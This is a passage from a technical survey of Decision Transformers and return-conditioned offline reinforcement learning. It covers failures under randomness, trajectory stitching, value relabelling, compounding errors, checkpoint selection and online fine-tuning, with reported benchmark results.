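The risky action the model picks is also worse at matching the target return, even though only that action can return 5. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) measures this match as the average absolute difference between the target and the achieved return. With a target of 5, the safe action always misses by 4 points. The risky action misses by 6 points nine times out of ten, for an average of 5.4.

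#### Returns of only 0 or 1

Conditioning is safer when the return just records success or failure. Let $q(a)$ be the success rate of action $a$. Asking for a return of 1 weights each action by $\beta(a)\,q(a)$, and for a single decision the resulting success rate works out as

$$\text{average of } q + \frac{\text{variance of } q}{\text{average of } q}$$

where the averages are over the behaviour policy's choices. This is never lower than the success rate of cloning, but the gain is small if the actions differ little. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) treats the general case. It traces the luck failures to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the user actually wants. When the two agree, conditioning improves on the behaviour policy, though often by too little.

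An example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows how far return conditioning can fall short of the best policy. Suppose one action succeeds 99% of the time, but the behaviour policy takes it in only 1% of cases. In the other 99%, the policy takes an action that succeeds 1% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded successes, so a model conditioned on success picks each with probability one half. It succeeds 50% of the time, compared with about 2% for behaviour cloning and 99% for always taking the better action.

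### A theorem and when it is informative

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1. It has three conditions:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, at least a share $\alpha_f$ of the recorded episodes has exactly the target return.
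- Near-deterministic dynamics: each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the environment departs from them with probability at most $\epsilon$. The starting state may be random.
- Consistent targets: the target falls by exactly the reward received, $f(s) = f(s') + r$. The subtraction in a normal rollout ensures this.

If all three hold, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_1}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2$$

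where $f(s_1)$ is the initial target and $J(\pi_f)$ is the average return of the policy that pursues it.

The $1/\alpha_f$ term is easiest to understand for a single decision. Unusual outcomes happen in at most a share $\epsilon$ of episodes, and at least a share $\alpha_f$ reach the target return. Lucky episodes can therefore make up as much as $\epsilon/\alpha_f$ of those that reach the target. If 1% of outcomes are unusual and 2% of episodes reach the target, half of that 2% could be luck. The $H^2$ factor arises because something unusual can happen at each of $H$ steps, and each such event can lower the return by up to $H$.

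No policy can fall short by more than $H$, since returns lie between 0 and $H$. The bound is therefore empty once $\epsilon(1/\alpha_f + 2)H$ reaches 1, which happens quickly:

| Steps $H$ | Coverage $\alpha_f$ | Randomness $\epsilon$ | Bound on the shortfall | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 12 (empty) | 10 |
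| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 100.2 (empty) | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 120 (empty) | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 1.2 | 100 |

If episodes last 100 steps and one in ten reaches the target return, the guarantee is no longer useful even when only one step in a thousand has an unexpected outcome.

A model can still hit its target when the bound is empty, however. In the gamble, with returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the bound is 2.2 for the target of 5 and 0.4 for the target of 1, which becomes 0.33 after rescaling. Both bounds are larger than the rescaled targets and therefore empty, yet the model hits the second target exactly and misses the first by almost the full range. The theorem is most useful in deterministic or nearly deterministic environments. If nothing is random and the data contain the best possible return from every starting state, a model asked for that return behaves optimally.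 *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that, in a specific mathematical sense, the policies and their values are continuous at deterministic environments, so a little randomness need not cause a sudden collapse.

### Rare returns and targets beyond the data

Coverage can fail even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed an example in which the first action leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, the right action earns a reward of 1 per step, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, the right action earns 0.5, and the policy takes it half the time.

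On the better branch, a return of $k$ requires $k$ right actions and has a probability proportional to $0.1^k$. On the worse branch it requires $2k$ right actions, but the probability is higher, at $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. So a user who asks for a return of 5 gets the worse branch 99% of the time. Only targets above $H/2$ select the better branch, and with 20 steps, at most one recorded episode in ten billion has such a return. A value-based method can learn from examples of the individual steps, without a complete good episode, that repeating the right action on the better branch gives a higher return.

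They tested a similar problem with neural networks. A point moves around a plane, and the data are 100 random walks that drift towards the top right. The reward is 1 for each step in the central goal and -1 for each step in a ring around it. The ring is larger than the goal, so even a walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, and few episodes, if any, had a positive return. Neither the Decision Transformer nor the MLP from *RvS* learned to achieve a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, the return-conditioned methods did well, although the best value-based method did better.

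In the same paper, however, the Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods on D4RL's pen task with just 25 human demonstrations. The demonstrations were good and the rewards dense, but the data covered few states, which makes values hard to learn. With 5,000 expert episodes, the value-based methods caught up. Each result uses three seeds and the best of several settings for each method.

In the extreme case, the target is above every recorded return and the network has to extrapolate, as in the corridor example. Chen and colleagues reported that their model could sometimes extrapolate in Seaquest when the target exceeded the best recorded return. The model scored poorly in that game, so it had plenty of room to improve.

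In a real product, nobody wants to find a workable target by trial and error. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025), about a system that schedules notifications, warns that the return can differ drastically from a target outside a reasonable range. Its model instead learns to predict the return-to-go from the history, and the operator asks for a quantile, such as the 90th percentile of returns. (A large Atari model in a later case goes further and chooses its own target.)

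Setting the target return to a quantile of the returns in the dataset keeps it within the range of the data but does not remove the effect of luck. In the gamble example, 45% of episodes return −1, 50% return 1 and 5% return 5. The 90th percentile is 1, which leads the model to choose the safe action, but the 96th is 5, which leads it to choose the gamble.

### Conditioning on average returns

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, worked out which targets a model can reliably reach. A target is reliably achievable if and only if the environment's transition probabilities in the recorded episodes that reached it are the same as in the full data. In the gamble, the risky action won in every episode that returned 5, but it actually wins one time in ten. A model trained on those episodes learns to act as if the risky action always wins.

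Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes. It has three stages:

1. A network reads the episodes and sorts them into clusters. Its training objective favours cluster labels that help a second network predict the agent's actions, and penalises labels that help a third network predict the environment's next state.
2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
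3. A Decision Transformer trains as usual, with these averages in place of the recorded returns.

The clustering objective needs both the penalty and the action term. Without the penalty, winning and losing gambles could end up in different clusters, and the labels would still reflect luck. The network could also put every episode into one cluster if the action term were missing. In the gamble, the ideal result is one cluster of safe choices with an average of 1 and one of risky choices with an average of −0.4. No training example is then labelled 5, and conditioning on the highest label, 1, produces the safe choice, which is the better action.

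Paster and colleagues built three tasks to test this:

- Gambling: the data come from random choices among three actions. One always pays 1. Another also pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so a third of the recorded returns of 1 come from a bad gamble. A model that asks for 1 should average −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17.
- Connect Four: the opponent plays perfectly, except that with a 20% chance it fails to block the rightmost column. Half the data come from a near-optimal player and half from one that only ever plays that column and hopes for the best.
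- 2048: a sliding-tile game in which new tiles appear at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it builds a tile worth 128. The data mix a trained expert with random play.

The table shows the best average return over the targets tried, with three seeds. The maximum is 1 in every task.

| Task | DT | The same with an MLP | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 ± 0.24 | −0.05 ± 0.27 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 1.0 ± 0.0 |
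| Connect Four | 0.8 ± 0.07 | 0.24 ± 0.15 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.03 |
| 2048 | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.56 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score of 0.8 is doubtful, because the paper's text puts the return-conditioned agent at no more than 0.2, or a 60% win rate, which is close to the MLP's result. The Decision Transformer beats CQL if its score is 0.8 but clearly loses to it if the score is 0.2. ESPER is ahead of both in either case.

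In 2048, training on all five million steps instead of 5% of them did not improve the return-conditioned model, as one would expect if the problem is what the model learns to predict. ESPER got closer to its targets with more data, and users could set its win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Because the return in 2048 is 0 or 1, the success-rate formula is a better guide to the Decision Transformer's result than the gambling explanation. The formula predicts a policy that improves on the data without reaching the best play.

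On the nearly deterministic D4RL robot tasks, ESPER averages 64.2 and the Decision Transformer 62.7 across nine datasets, so ESPER does little harm where it isn't needed. This is also expected in theory, because when the next state is already predictable, the penalty has no effect, and each episode can form its own cluster and keep its own return.

ESPER's main drawback is its training. It needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and two of its networks train against each other, which makes the result sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Paster and colleagues tuned the number of clusters and the weight of the action term separately for each environment. They also designed the three tasks to expose the weakness of return conditioning, so ESPER's lead on them is a poor guide to its advantage on a typical dataset.

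### Randomness in a simulated phone network

Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026), in *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, tested the methods on a more practical problem. In mobile-env, a cellular network simulator, the agent controls three base stations that serve five moving users. At each step it can raise, lower or keep the signal strength each station requires before a user may connect. Nobody connects if the requirement is too high, but if it is too low, every user connects to every station and the stations have too little capacity to share. The reward depends on the users' data rates.

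The dataset contains 500 expert and 500 medium episodes of 100 steps each. Randomness comes from the users' movements and from fading, a fluctuation in signal strength that affects only the rewards. Helson and colleagues also used LunarLander with and without random wind. Besides the Decision Transformer and CQL, they tested the Critic-Guided Decision Transformer, which adds a learned estimate of each action's expected return to the training loss. They scaled scores as in D4RL.

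| Setting | DT | Critic-Guided DT | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, no wind | 90.4 | 91.7 | 101.2 |
| LunarLander, strong wind | 83.5 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Network, limited movement | 95.1 | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| Network, high movement | 81.5 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| High movement, mild fading | 83.6 | 77.5 | 92.6 |
| High movement, moderate fading | 84.2 | 82.4 | 89.3 |
| High movement, severe fading | 47.7 | 80.4 | 94.0 |

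Helson and colleagues recommend CQL as the most robust method, but most of the differences in score are too small to support a ranking. Each score averages 30 test episodes, apparently from a single trained model, and with high movement the standard deviation across episodes is about 50. That gives a standard error of about 9 points, so 81.5, 83.0 and 84.8 are effectively the same score. The Decision Transformer's collapse under severe fading is much more convincing, because it scores 46 points below CQL, a gap of nearly three standard errors.

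CQL appears to improve under severe fading partly because its scores are relative to the expert's return in each setting, and the expert's average return fell from 67.7 without fading to 49.0 with it.

The Decision Transformer does better here than the theory might suggest. It matched CQL when user movement was limited and was close behind when movement was high. Helson and colleagues suggest that its memory helps, because users walk in straight lines and so past signal strengths predict future ones. CQL sees only the current state. The plain Decision Transformer also scored higher than the critic-guided version under mild and moderate fading, though Helson and colleagues did not exhaustively tune the critic-guided version for those settings.

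They then removed parts of the high-movement dataset:

| Data removed | DT | Critic-Guided DT | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Half the medium episodes | 81.7 | 83.5 | 82.3 |
| Half the expert episodes | 59.9 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Half of both | 73.2 | 78.1 | 81.0 |

The Decision Transformer scored 73.2 when trained on 250 expert and 250 medium episodes, and 59.9 when trained on 250 expert and 500 medium episodes. The extra data seems to have made it worse. Bayes' rule would explain this, because with high movement the medium policy sometimes beats the expert by chance, and doubling the number of medium episodes doubles the odds that a high-return episode came from the medium policy. The differences are again only one or two standard errors, so the pattern is plausible but not established. It does qualify the earlier finding, from robot tasks with little randomness, that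 adding worse trajectories never hurt the Decision Transformer.

Calibration curves also show the effect of randomness. With limited movement, the achieved return was flat at low targets, rose with the target, then flattened again. With high movement, both transformer models followed their targets less closely, although the critic-guided one still matched targets of 60 to 65 fairly well, where most of the data lie.

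### Stitching two trajectories

A return-conditioned model can also miss the best behaviour when nothing is random and every necessary step is in the data. Suppose two recorded trajectories cross at state X:

- The first starts at A, earns 3 on the way to X, then turns left and earns nothing. Its return is 3.
- The second starts at B, earns nothing on the way to X, then turns right and earns 5. Its return is 5.

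The best plan from A is to go to X and turn right, for a total return of 8, but no recorded trajectory does this. If the user asks for a return of 3 at A, the remaining target at X is 0, and the model turns left as in the first recording. If the user asks for 8, that target never appears at A in the data.

Suppose the model goes to X anyway, because that is the only move recorded from A. The remaining target is then 8 − 3 = 5. A model given only the current state and target turns right, because they match the second recording exactly. A Decision Transformer is also given the earlier part of the episode, which began at A, and every recorded episode from A turned left at X. Its memory helped in Atari and in the phone network but is a disadvantage here.

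Brandfonbrener and colleagues found this difference in a maze experiment. One group of recordings led from the start to the middle of the maze and beyond, and another led from the side to the goal. The MLP from *RvS* combined them almost as well as the value-based methods did, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When the researchers added recordings that led from the start in the wrong direction, the MLP failed too. In the first test, it had reached the point where the two groups crossed by imitating the usual first move, so the high target had not helped it find the route.

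One remedy is to change the target during the episode. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) drops the requirement that targets be consistent and sets the target at each step to the best return that the data support from there. In the example, the target would be 3 at A and 5 at X. This can work for a model without memory, but a Decision Transformer would still have no recording that starts at A and turns right.

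Stitching is also limited because it can only recombine recorded actions. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) tested whether a model could pick a better action that was missing from the data at a given state. The Decision Transformer did this poorly, while variants that adjusted the action using a learned value function succeeded.

### Relabelling returns with learned values

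Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, changed the labels in the training data instead. They first trained CQL to estimate $\hat{V}(s)$, the return a good policy could still earn from state $s$. Then they went through each trajectory from the end to the beginning and computed new returns-to-go:

$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\left(R_t, \hat{V}(s_t)\right)$$

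If the estimate is higher than what the trajectory went on to earn, it replaces the recorded return. CQL keeps its estimates low, so an estimate above the recorded return is supposed to be a reliable sign that a higher return was possible. In the example, CQL would learn from the second trajectory that X is worth 5.

| Recorded step | Reward | Recorded return-to-go | New return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
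| A to X | 3 | 3 | 3 + max(0, 5) = 8 |
| X, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to X | 0 | 5 | 0 + max(5, 5) = 5 |
| X, right | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The data now includes a target of 8 at A, and the remaining target of 5 at X points to the right turn. The model still has to generalise a little, because no training window contains both A and the right turn. It must learn to rely on the current target more than on where the episode started.

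On a small grid with only poor random episodes, this raised the average reward from 15.9 to 42.2 over ten seeds, compared with 40.0 for CQL. Mazes that require stitching gave a more mixed picture. These scores are for rewards given only at the goal, with five seeds:

| Maze | DT | Q-learning DT | Q-learning DT, discounted labels | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 | 94.7 |
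| Medium | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 | 41.8 |
| Large | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 | 49.6 |

Relabelling improved results in all three mazes, but they still fell short of CQL's, and the discount explains much of the gap. CQL multiplies future rewards by 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. Its estimates therefore often fall below the recorded returns, which are undiscounted, and when they do, the relabelling rule doesn't use them. When Yamagata and colleagues discounted the labels too, the gap mostly closed, but the large maze needed a different discount from the others.

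Estimates that are too high do more damage. If CQL valued X at 9, the label at A would become 12. A model asked for 12 would reach X with 9 remaining, which no recorded action there can earn. Something similar happened on Walker's medium-replay data when all rewards were moved to the end of each trajectory. CQL overestimated most states, and relabelling cut the score from 51.6 to 29.6. A more conservative version of CQL raised it to 46.9, still below the plain Decision Transformer. Relabelling did not consistently help on the ordinary robot tasks with dense rewards.

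Helson and colleagues had the same difficulty. Q-learning Decision Transformer had the highest score in the network with limited movement (95.8), though its lead was well within the noise. It scored below every other method in the network with high movement (78.3) and in LunarLander with and without wind (80.0 in both). The team found that CQL ranked the actions correctly but often gave them unrealistic absolute values, and that training it for longer made it unstable. CQL needs only the ranking to choose an action, but relabelling adds the values to real rewards, so the values themselves must be accurate.

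Even perfectly accurate value estimates would not remove luck from the labels, because taking the maximum keeps any recorded return that is higher than the estimate. In the gamble, a winning episode keeps its label of 5, so asking the model for 5 still leads it to choose the risky action.

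## Why a low training loss does not guarantee good behaviour

A Decision Transformer trained on suitable data and given a realistic target return can still fail when it acts. During training, its input histories come from recorded data, but in a rollout they consist of the model's own actions and their consequences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this as one of the method's limitations, because errors can accumulate in use even when the loss on recorded actions is low.

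Suppose a model learned to drive from recordings in which the car stays near the middle of its lane. If the model steers slightly too far to the right, the next observation shows the car off centre, a situation few recordings contain. With a context length of 20, the steering error also stays in the model's input for the next 19 decisions, and the car's position may stay wrong for longer. The training loss can't reflect any of this, because the recorded driver never made the mistake.

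### How a 1% error accumulates

Suppose the model has a 1% chance of picking a wrong action at each step, regardless of what happened before. The probability of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so about 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one mistake.

The cost of a mistake depends on whether the model can recover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) works through the case in which the model is lost from its first mistake onwards. With error rate $\epsilon$ and $H$ steps, the first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. The average number of spoiled steps is therefore

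$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)$$

| Episode length | Episodes without a mistake | Steps lost if the model recovers at once | Steps lost if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 901 |

If the agent cannot recover from a mistake, lengthening the episode from 10 to 100 steps multiplies the lost reward by about 70. As long as mistakes are rare, the lost reward grows with the square of the episode length.

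The independence assumption is unrealistic. After a mistake, the model is in a less familiar situation, so its error rate probably rises above 1%. Mistakes may also cluster in a few hard episodes, in which case more than 37% of episodes would have none. Continuous actions can't be clearly divided into right and wrong, and a small deviation can grow by itself. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a problem in which the lower bound on the damage grows by a factor of 17/16 per step until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that can multiply a small early error by about 380.

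The classic remedy is to train on the states the learner itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed the DAgger algorithm for this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method, in which the learner acts, an expert supplies the correct actions for the states it visited, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. An offline Decision Transformer can't use this method because it has no expert to supply those actions.

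### Detecting an unfamiliar history

*Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, September 2026) studies what it calls rollout context mismatch, in which the model conditions on histories that its training distribution does not contain.

To measure it, they trained a separate probe network to predict the next state from the recorded history and action. They froze the probe, ran it alongside a plain Decision Transformer, and averaged its squared error over the last ten steps to reduce the effect of single spikes. Their threshold was the 95th percentile of the same average on held-out recordings. In a medium-sized simulated maze, the median error rose above the threshold and stayed there for long stretches, more often as the episode went on. The error was above the threshold for 45% of the plain model's steps.

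Gautam and colleagues say that this persistent error precedes the collapse in return, which would make it a useful early warning. But they don't report how long before the collapse it appears, and they show the pattern only in this maze. The maze requires stitching, which gives a Decision Transformer another reason to fail there. A model that has already taken a wrong route could produce high prediction errors as a result.

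#### Filtering histories before ranking actions

Their method uses the prediction error to decide how much history the model should receive. *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) had already shown that the context can be shorter in use than in training. Always cutting it to one step isn't a safe fix, given how badly that worked on Atari. Trust Guided Decision Transformer instead chooses a length at every step:

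1. The model proposes one action from each of four histories, covering the last 1, 5, 10 and 20 timesteps.
2. The program discards every length whose average prediction error over the previous ten steps exceeds the threshold.
3. A critic, trained beforehand and then frozen, ranks the actions from the remaining lengths, and the program executes the best one. If no length passes, it uses the one-step history.
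4. Once the next state is known, the program updates the error for all four lengths.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05. The critic gives its highest score to the action from the ten-step history, but that history has a recent error of 0.08, so the filter rejects it. The program instead takes the action with the second-highest score, which came from the five-step history, where the error is 0.03. An action is equally good in a given state whichever history produced it, so a perfect critic would make the filter unnecessary. The filter can only help where the critic scores actions from unreliable histories too highly.

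This requires extra training, in which the model learns to predict the next state itself, replacing the probe. The critic also shifts the model's actions towards higher values, but keeps them within a narrow range of the recorded actions.

#### Results and ablations

The evaluation covers 22 D4RL tasks, with three seeds and 100 episodes per seed. The table gives the average scores in each group. VDT is an earlier Decision Transformer with value guidance.

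| Tasks | DT | VDT | Trust Guided DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9) | 76.2 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| Adroit, a robot hand (6) | 32.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Kitchen (2) | 54.4 | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Maze2D (2) | 19.6 | 74.2 | 79.1 |
| AntMaze (3) | 44.3 | 76.7 | 84.7 |

The new method beats VDT on 18 of the 22 tasks, though mostly by small margins. Gautam and colleagues took most of the baseline scores from other papers, so differences in code or evaluation could account for a point or two. Its lead on AntMaze comes entirely from one maze, where the new method scored 60 and VDT 30. IQL, a conventional value-based method, scored 70 on that maze.

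The ablations are more informative because they compare different ways of running the same trained model. The percentages show how often the prediction error of the history in use exceeded the threshold.

| Task | Full history | One step whenever error is high | Critic only | Filter, then critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, medium | 56.3 (30%) | 58.2 (12%) | 60.1 (29%) | 68.6 (9%) |
| Maze2D, U-shaped | 85.9 (26%) | 83.2 (10%) | 87.1 (24%) | 91.3 (8%) |
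| AntMaze, medium | 51.2 (34%) | 47.6 (15%) | 53.4 (32%) | 60.7 (12%) |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.5 (10%) | 108.3 (5%) | 112.0 (9%) | 111.3 (5%) |

Filtering first scored higher than using the critic alone on 19 of the 22 tasks and less than a point lower on the other three. The largest gain was 8.5 points, in the medium maze, though the score for the same method there is 68.6 in this comparison and 66.1 in the paper's main results.

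The lower percentages are weak evidence because the filter selects histories that fall below the threshold. Cutting the history to one step also reduced the percentages by roughly half or more, but it lowered the score on 20 of the 22 tasks, so a low prediction error is not enough for a high return. A useful control would discard history lengths at random, as often as the filter does, to test whether filtering by prediction error removes the right ones.

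The training changes also raised the score more than the filter did. With the full history, the plain model scored 8.7 in the medium maze. Adding next-state prediction raised this to 10.2, adding the critic raised it to 35.9, and adding both raised it to 56.7. The filter then added another 12 points. These results fit poorly with the paper's claim that the input, not the policy, causes the failure.

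The evidence for both the early warning and the filter comes from the group's own tests, which used only tasks where the model receives the state directly, without images. The group acknowledges that the threshold has no statistical guarantee once the model's own actions shape the data. Each decision also takes about 2.5 milliseconds instead of 0.6.

### Balancing a pendulum

Keeping a pendulum upright leaves little room for error, because any tilt makes it fall faster. In *How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?*, Siebenborn, Belousov and colleagues (2022) tested the original Decision Transformer on such tasks. To find out whether the transformer was the useful part, they replaced it with an LSTM, an older recurrent network that reads its input one item at a time and carries a memory forward. They kept the returns, states and actions as inputs and called the result Decision LSTM.

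Some of the tests used a Furuta pendulum, which is mounted on a motor-driven rotating arm. The table shows average returns after training on expert data.

| Task | Expert data | DT | Decision LSTM | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo pendulum, balance | 1,000 | 455 | 985 | 62 |
| OpenAI pendulum, swing up and balance | −208 | −761 | −253 | −236 |
| Furuta, balance (simulated) | 5.95 | 0.46 | 5.93 | 1.82 |
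| Furuta, swing up and balance (simulated) | 2.93 | 0.74 | 1.79 | 0.87 |
| Furuta, balance (hardware) | 5.95 | 0.38 | 5.98 | 5.96 |
| Furuta, swing up and balance (hardware) | 2.93 | 0.38 | 1.11 | 0.22 |

Siebenborn (2022) reports in *Evaluating Decision Transformer Architecture on Robot Learning Tasks*, the thesis behind the paper, that the simulated results come from five seeds with 30 episodes each. The Decision Transformer typically held the simulated Furuta pendulum up for a few steps and then dropped it. It had no trouble with mountain car, which requires building momentum but no balancing.

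Behaviour cloning failed to balance the Furuta pendulum reliably in simulation but succeeded on hardware, probably because of the different starting positions. The simulated pendulum started 7.5 to 15 degrees off its target, while on hardware a conventional controller steadied the pendulum before the learned policy took over. A policy can do well without having learned to recover from errors if it stays in states like those in its training data.

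The study illustrates how fragile imitation can be, but it doesn't establish that compounding errors caused the Decision Transformer's failure. Siebenborn and colleagues did not report the model's action error on held-out data, so it may have fitted the expert poorly. They also kept the context length at 20, so the effect of a shorter history is unknown. Slow computation may have contributed on hardware, where the transformer took about twice as long per action as the LSTM, but not in simulation, which pauses until each action is computed.

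The transformer was not the useful part, at least on these tasks. Conditioning on the return may not have helped either, because changing the target return had no visible effect on either sequence model. That is unsurprising for the two balancing tasks, whose expert episodes all had nearly the same return. The hardware results deserve less weight, because the team tested only the best seed and because the paper describes training data recorded from the real pendulum, while the thesis describes simulated data.

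### Loss and return during training

Even successive checkpoints of one training run can behave very differently. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023), Block, Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts on Walker and other simulated robots, using deterministic tasks and plenty of data to make imitation as easy as possible. The loss on held-out data fell smoothly, but the return fluctuated widely, sometimes between consecutive updates. Transformers with a 32-step history showed the same instability.

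The swings in performance persisted even when every update used fresh expert data. Each update is slightly random because it uses a small batch, and the effects of the resulting changes in the policy grow over a 1,000-step rollout. Larger batches and a falling learning rate helped but required more computation. The effective fix that needed the least computation was to run the model with an exponential moving average of its weights, which gives recent updates more influence but smooths out the noise.

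Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss can select a policy that rarely succeeds. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues found that the best checkpoint on one robot-arm task succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the one with the lowest held-out loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. Using more held-out data did not improve the choice.

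Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared four types of imitation policy, none of them a Decision Transformer, in 930 attempts by a real arm to pick up a ball. The policy with the lowest error on held-out actions succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of its attempts the arm never moved. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always starts moving eventually, and a policy that predicts no movement is correct during the idle moments before that. When Cowling cut those moments from the training data, success in matched runs rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70.

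His comparison across policies is not entirely fair, since he measured their errors over different numbers of future steps. It also covers one task on one arm. Held-out error was still useful for spotting broken runs and deciding when to stop training.

### What to log, and which checkpoint to keep

The main quantity to log alongside the loss is the rollout return, measured at regular intervals for each training seed. Extra episodes make the estimate for one trained model more precise, but only extra seeds show how much the result depends on the training run. Ten episodes are too few for most comparisons because, by Cowling's estimate, they leave an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in a success rate.

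Testing each saved model at a single target return is not enough either. Running it at about five targets, spread over the returns in the data, gives a rough calibration curve. One more target, above the best recorded return, tests extrapolation.

Results should also be split by episode length and by time within the episode. *LongForcing* (2026), a paper on video-generating world models, points out that a test cannot detect failures that first appear after it ends. If each step had an independent 1% chance of error, 82% of 20-step tests would contain no mistake, but almost every 1,000-step episode would contain at least one. Logging the step at which each episode first goes wrong helps distinguish gradual drift from a policy that fails from the start. The prediction error of a frozen probe is also easy to log, but someone should check that it rises before failures and not only during them.

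The rule for choosing a checkpoint should be fixed before training. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 50 test episodes, the best will appear to succeed about 63% of the time by chance alone. One sound rule is to pick the checkpoint with the highest average return at preselected targets, then report its results on new episodes. Every method in a comparison should get the same number of checkpoints and test episodes. Where test rollouts are impossible, the final checkpoint with averaged weights is a reasonable default, and held-out action error can help detect broken runs.

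## Fine-tuning the model online with reinforcement learning

In online fine-tuning, a model first trained on recordings acts in the environment and continues training with its new episodes added to the data.

Online training is less stable than supervised training on fixed data, mainly because the data change with the policy. If a bad update makes a hopping robot fall after ten steps, online training continues on ten-step episodes, whereas a fixed dataset would still supply the same recordings and correct the error. The gradients are also noisier online. Supervised training has a target action for every step, while a return is one number for up to a thousand actions and depends partly on luck and the policy's random exploration.

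### Getting a transformer to train at all

*Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019) trained transformers from scratch on DMLab-30, a set of 30 simulated tasks. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a human gets 100. After 10 billion environment steps, an LSTM scored 99 and a standard 12-layer transformer scored 5.

Moving the layer normalisation raised the transformer's score to 107. The standard design normalised the residual stream after every addition. The new one normalised only the copy of the stream that each component takes as input, as Chen and colleagues later did in the Decision Transformer. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that this helps because the components add almost nothing to the stream at the start of training. The current observation then reaches the output nearly unchanged, so the agent can learn to react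 before it learns to remember.

They also replaced the addition itself with a learned gate:

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-z)\odot x + z\odot \hat{h}$$

Here $x$ is the stream, $\hat{h}$ is a candidate computed from the stream and the component's output, and each entry of $z$ lies between 0 and 1. A bias keeps $z$ small at first (about 0.12 if its other inputs are near zero), so each layer initially passes most of the stream through. The gated model scored 118. A thinner version with fewer parameters than the ungated models still scored 112, so size alone does not explain the gain.

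The gate also made training more reliable. Across 25 randomly chosen settings on a maze task that requires memory, the loss diverged in 16% of runs with only the normalisation change and in none with the gate. The standard transformer's loss never diverged either, although that model had learned almost nothing on DMLab-30, so a finite loss is a poor sign of learning.

The gate makes the model harder to analyse. Because $z$ depends on the input and shrinks the output of earlier layers, the final action score is no longer a plain sum of each component's output. The survey *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an alternative, T-Fixup, which chooses the initial weights so that training needs neither a learning-rate warm-up nor LayerNorm. That would suit analysis better. Online training remains difficult in practice, and the gridworld project described later abandoned its online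 transformer.

### Keeping the supervised loss

*Online Decision Transformer* (ODT) avoided most of these difficulties by continuing to predict actions. The model outputs a mean and a variance for each action instead of a single value, and the loss gains an entropy term:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \pi(a \mid s, g) - \lambda H$$

The entropy $H$ measures how widely the policy spreads its actions, $g$ is the return-to-go, and $\lambda$ adjusts itself during training to keep the entropy above a fixed floor. Training starts from a buffer filled with the best recorded episodes, then repeats these steps:

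1. Run one episode with a very high target, twice the expert's return, and sample actions at random from the model's distribution.
2. Replace the returns-to-go in that episode with the ones the model actually achieved.
3. Add the episode to the buffer, drop the oldest one, and make 300 updates.

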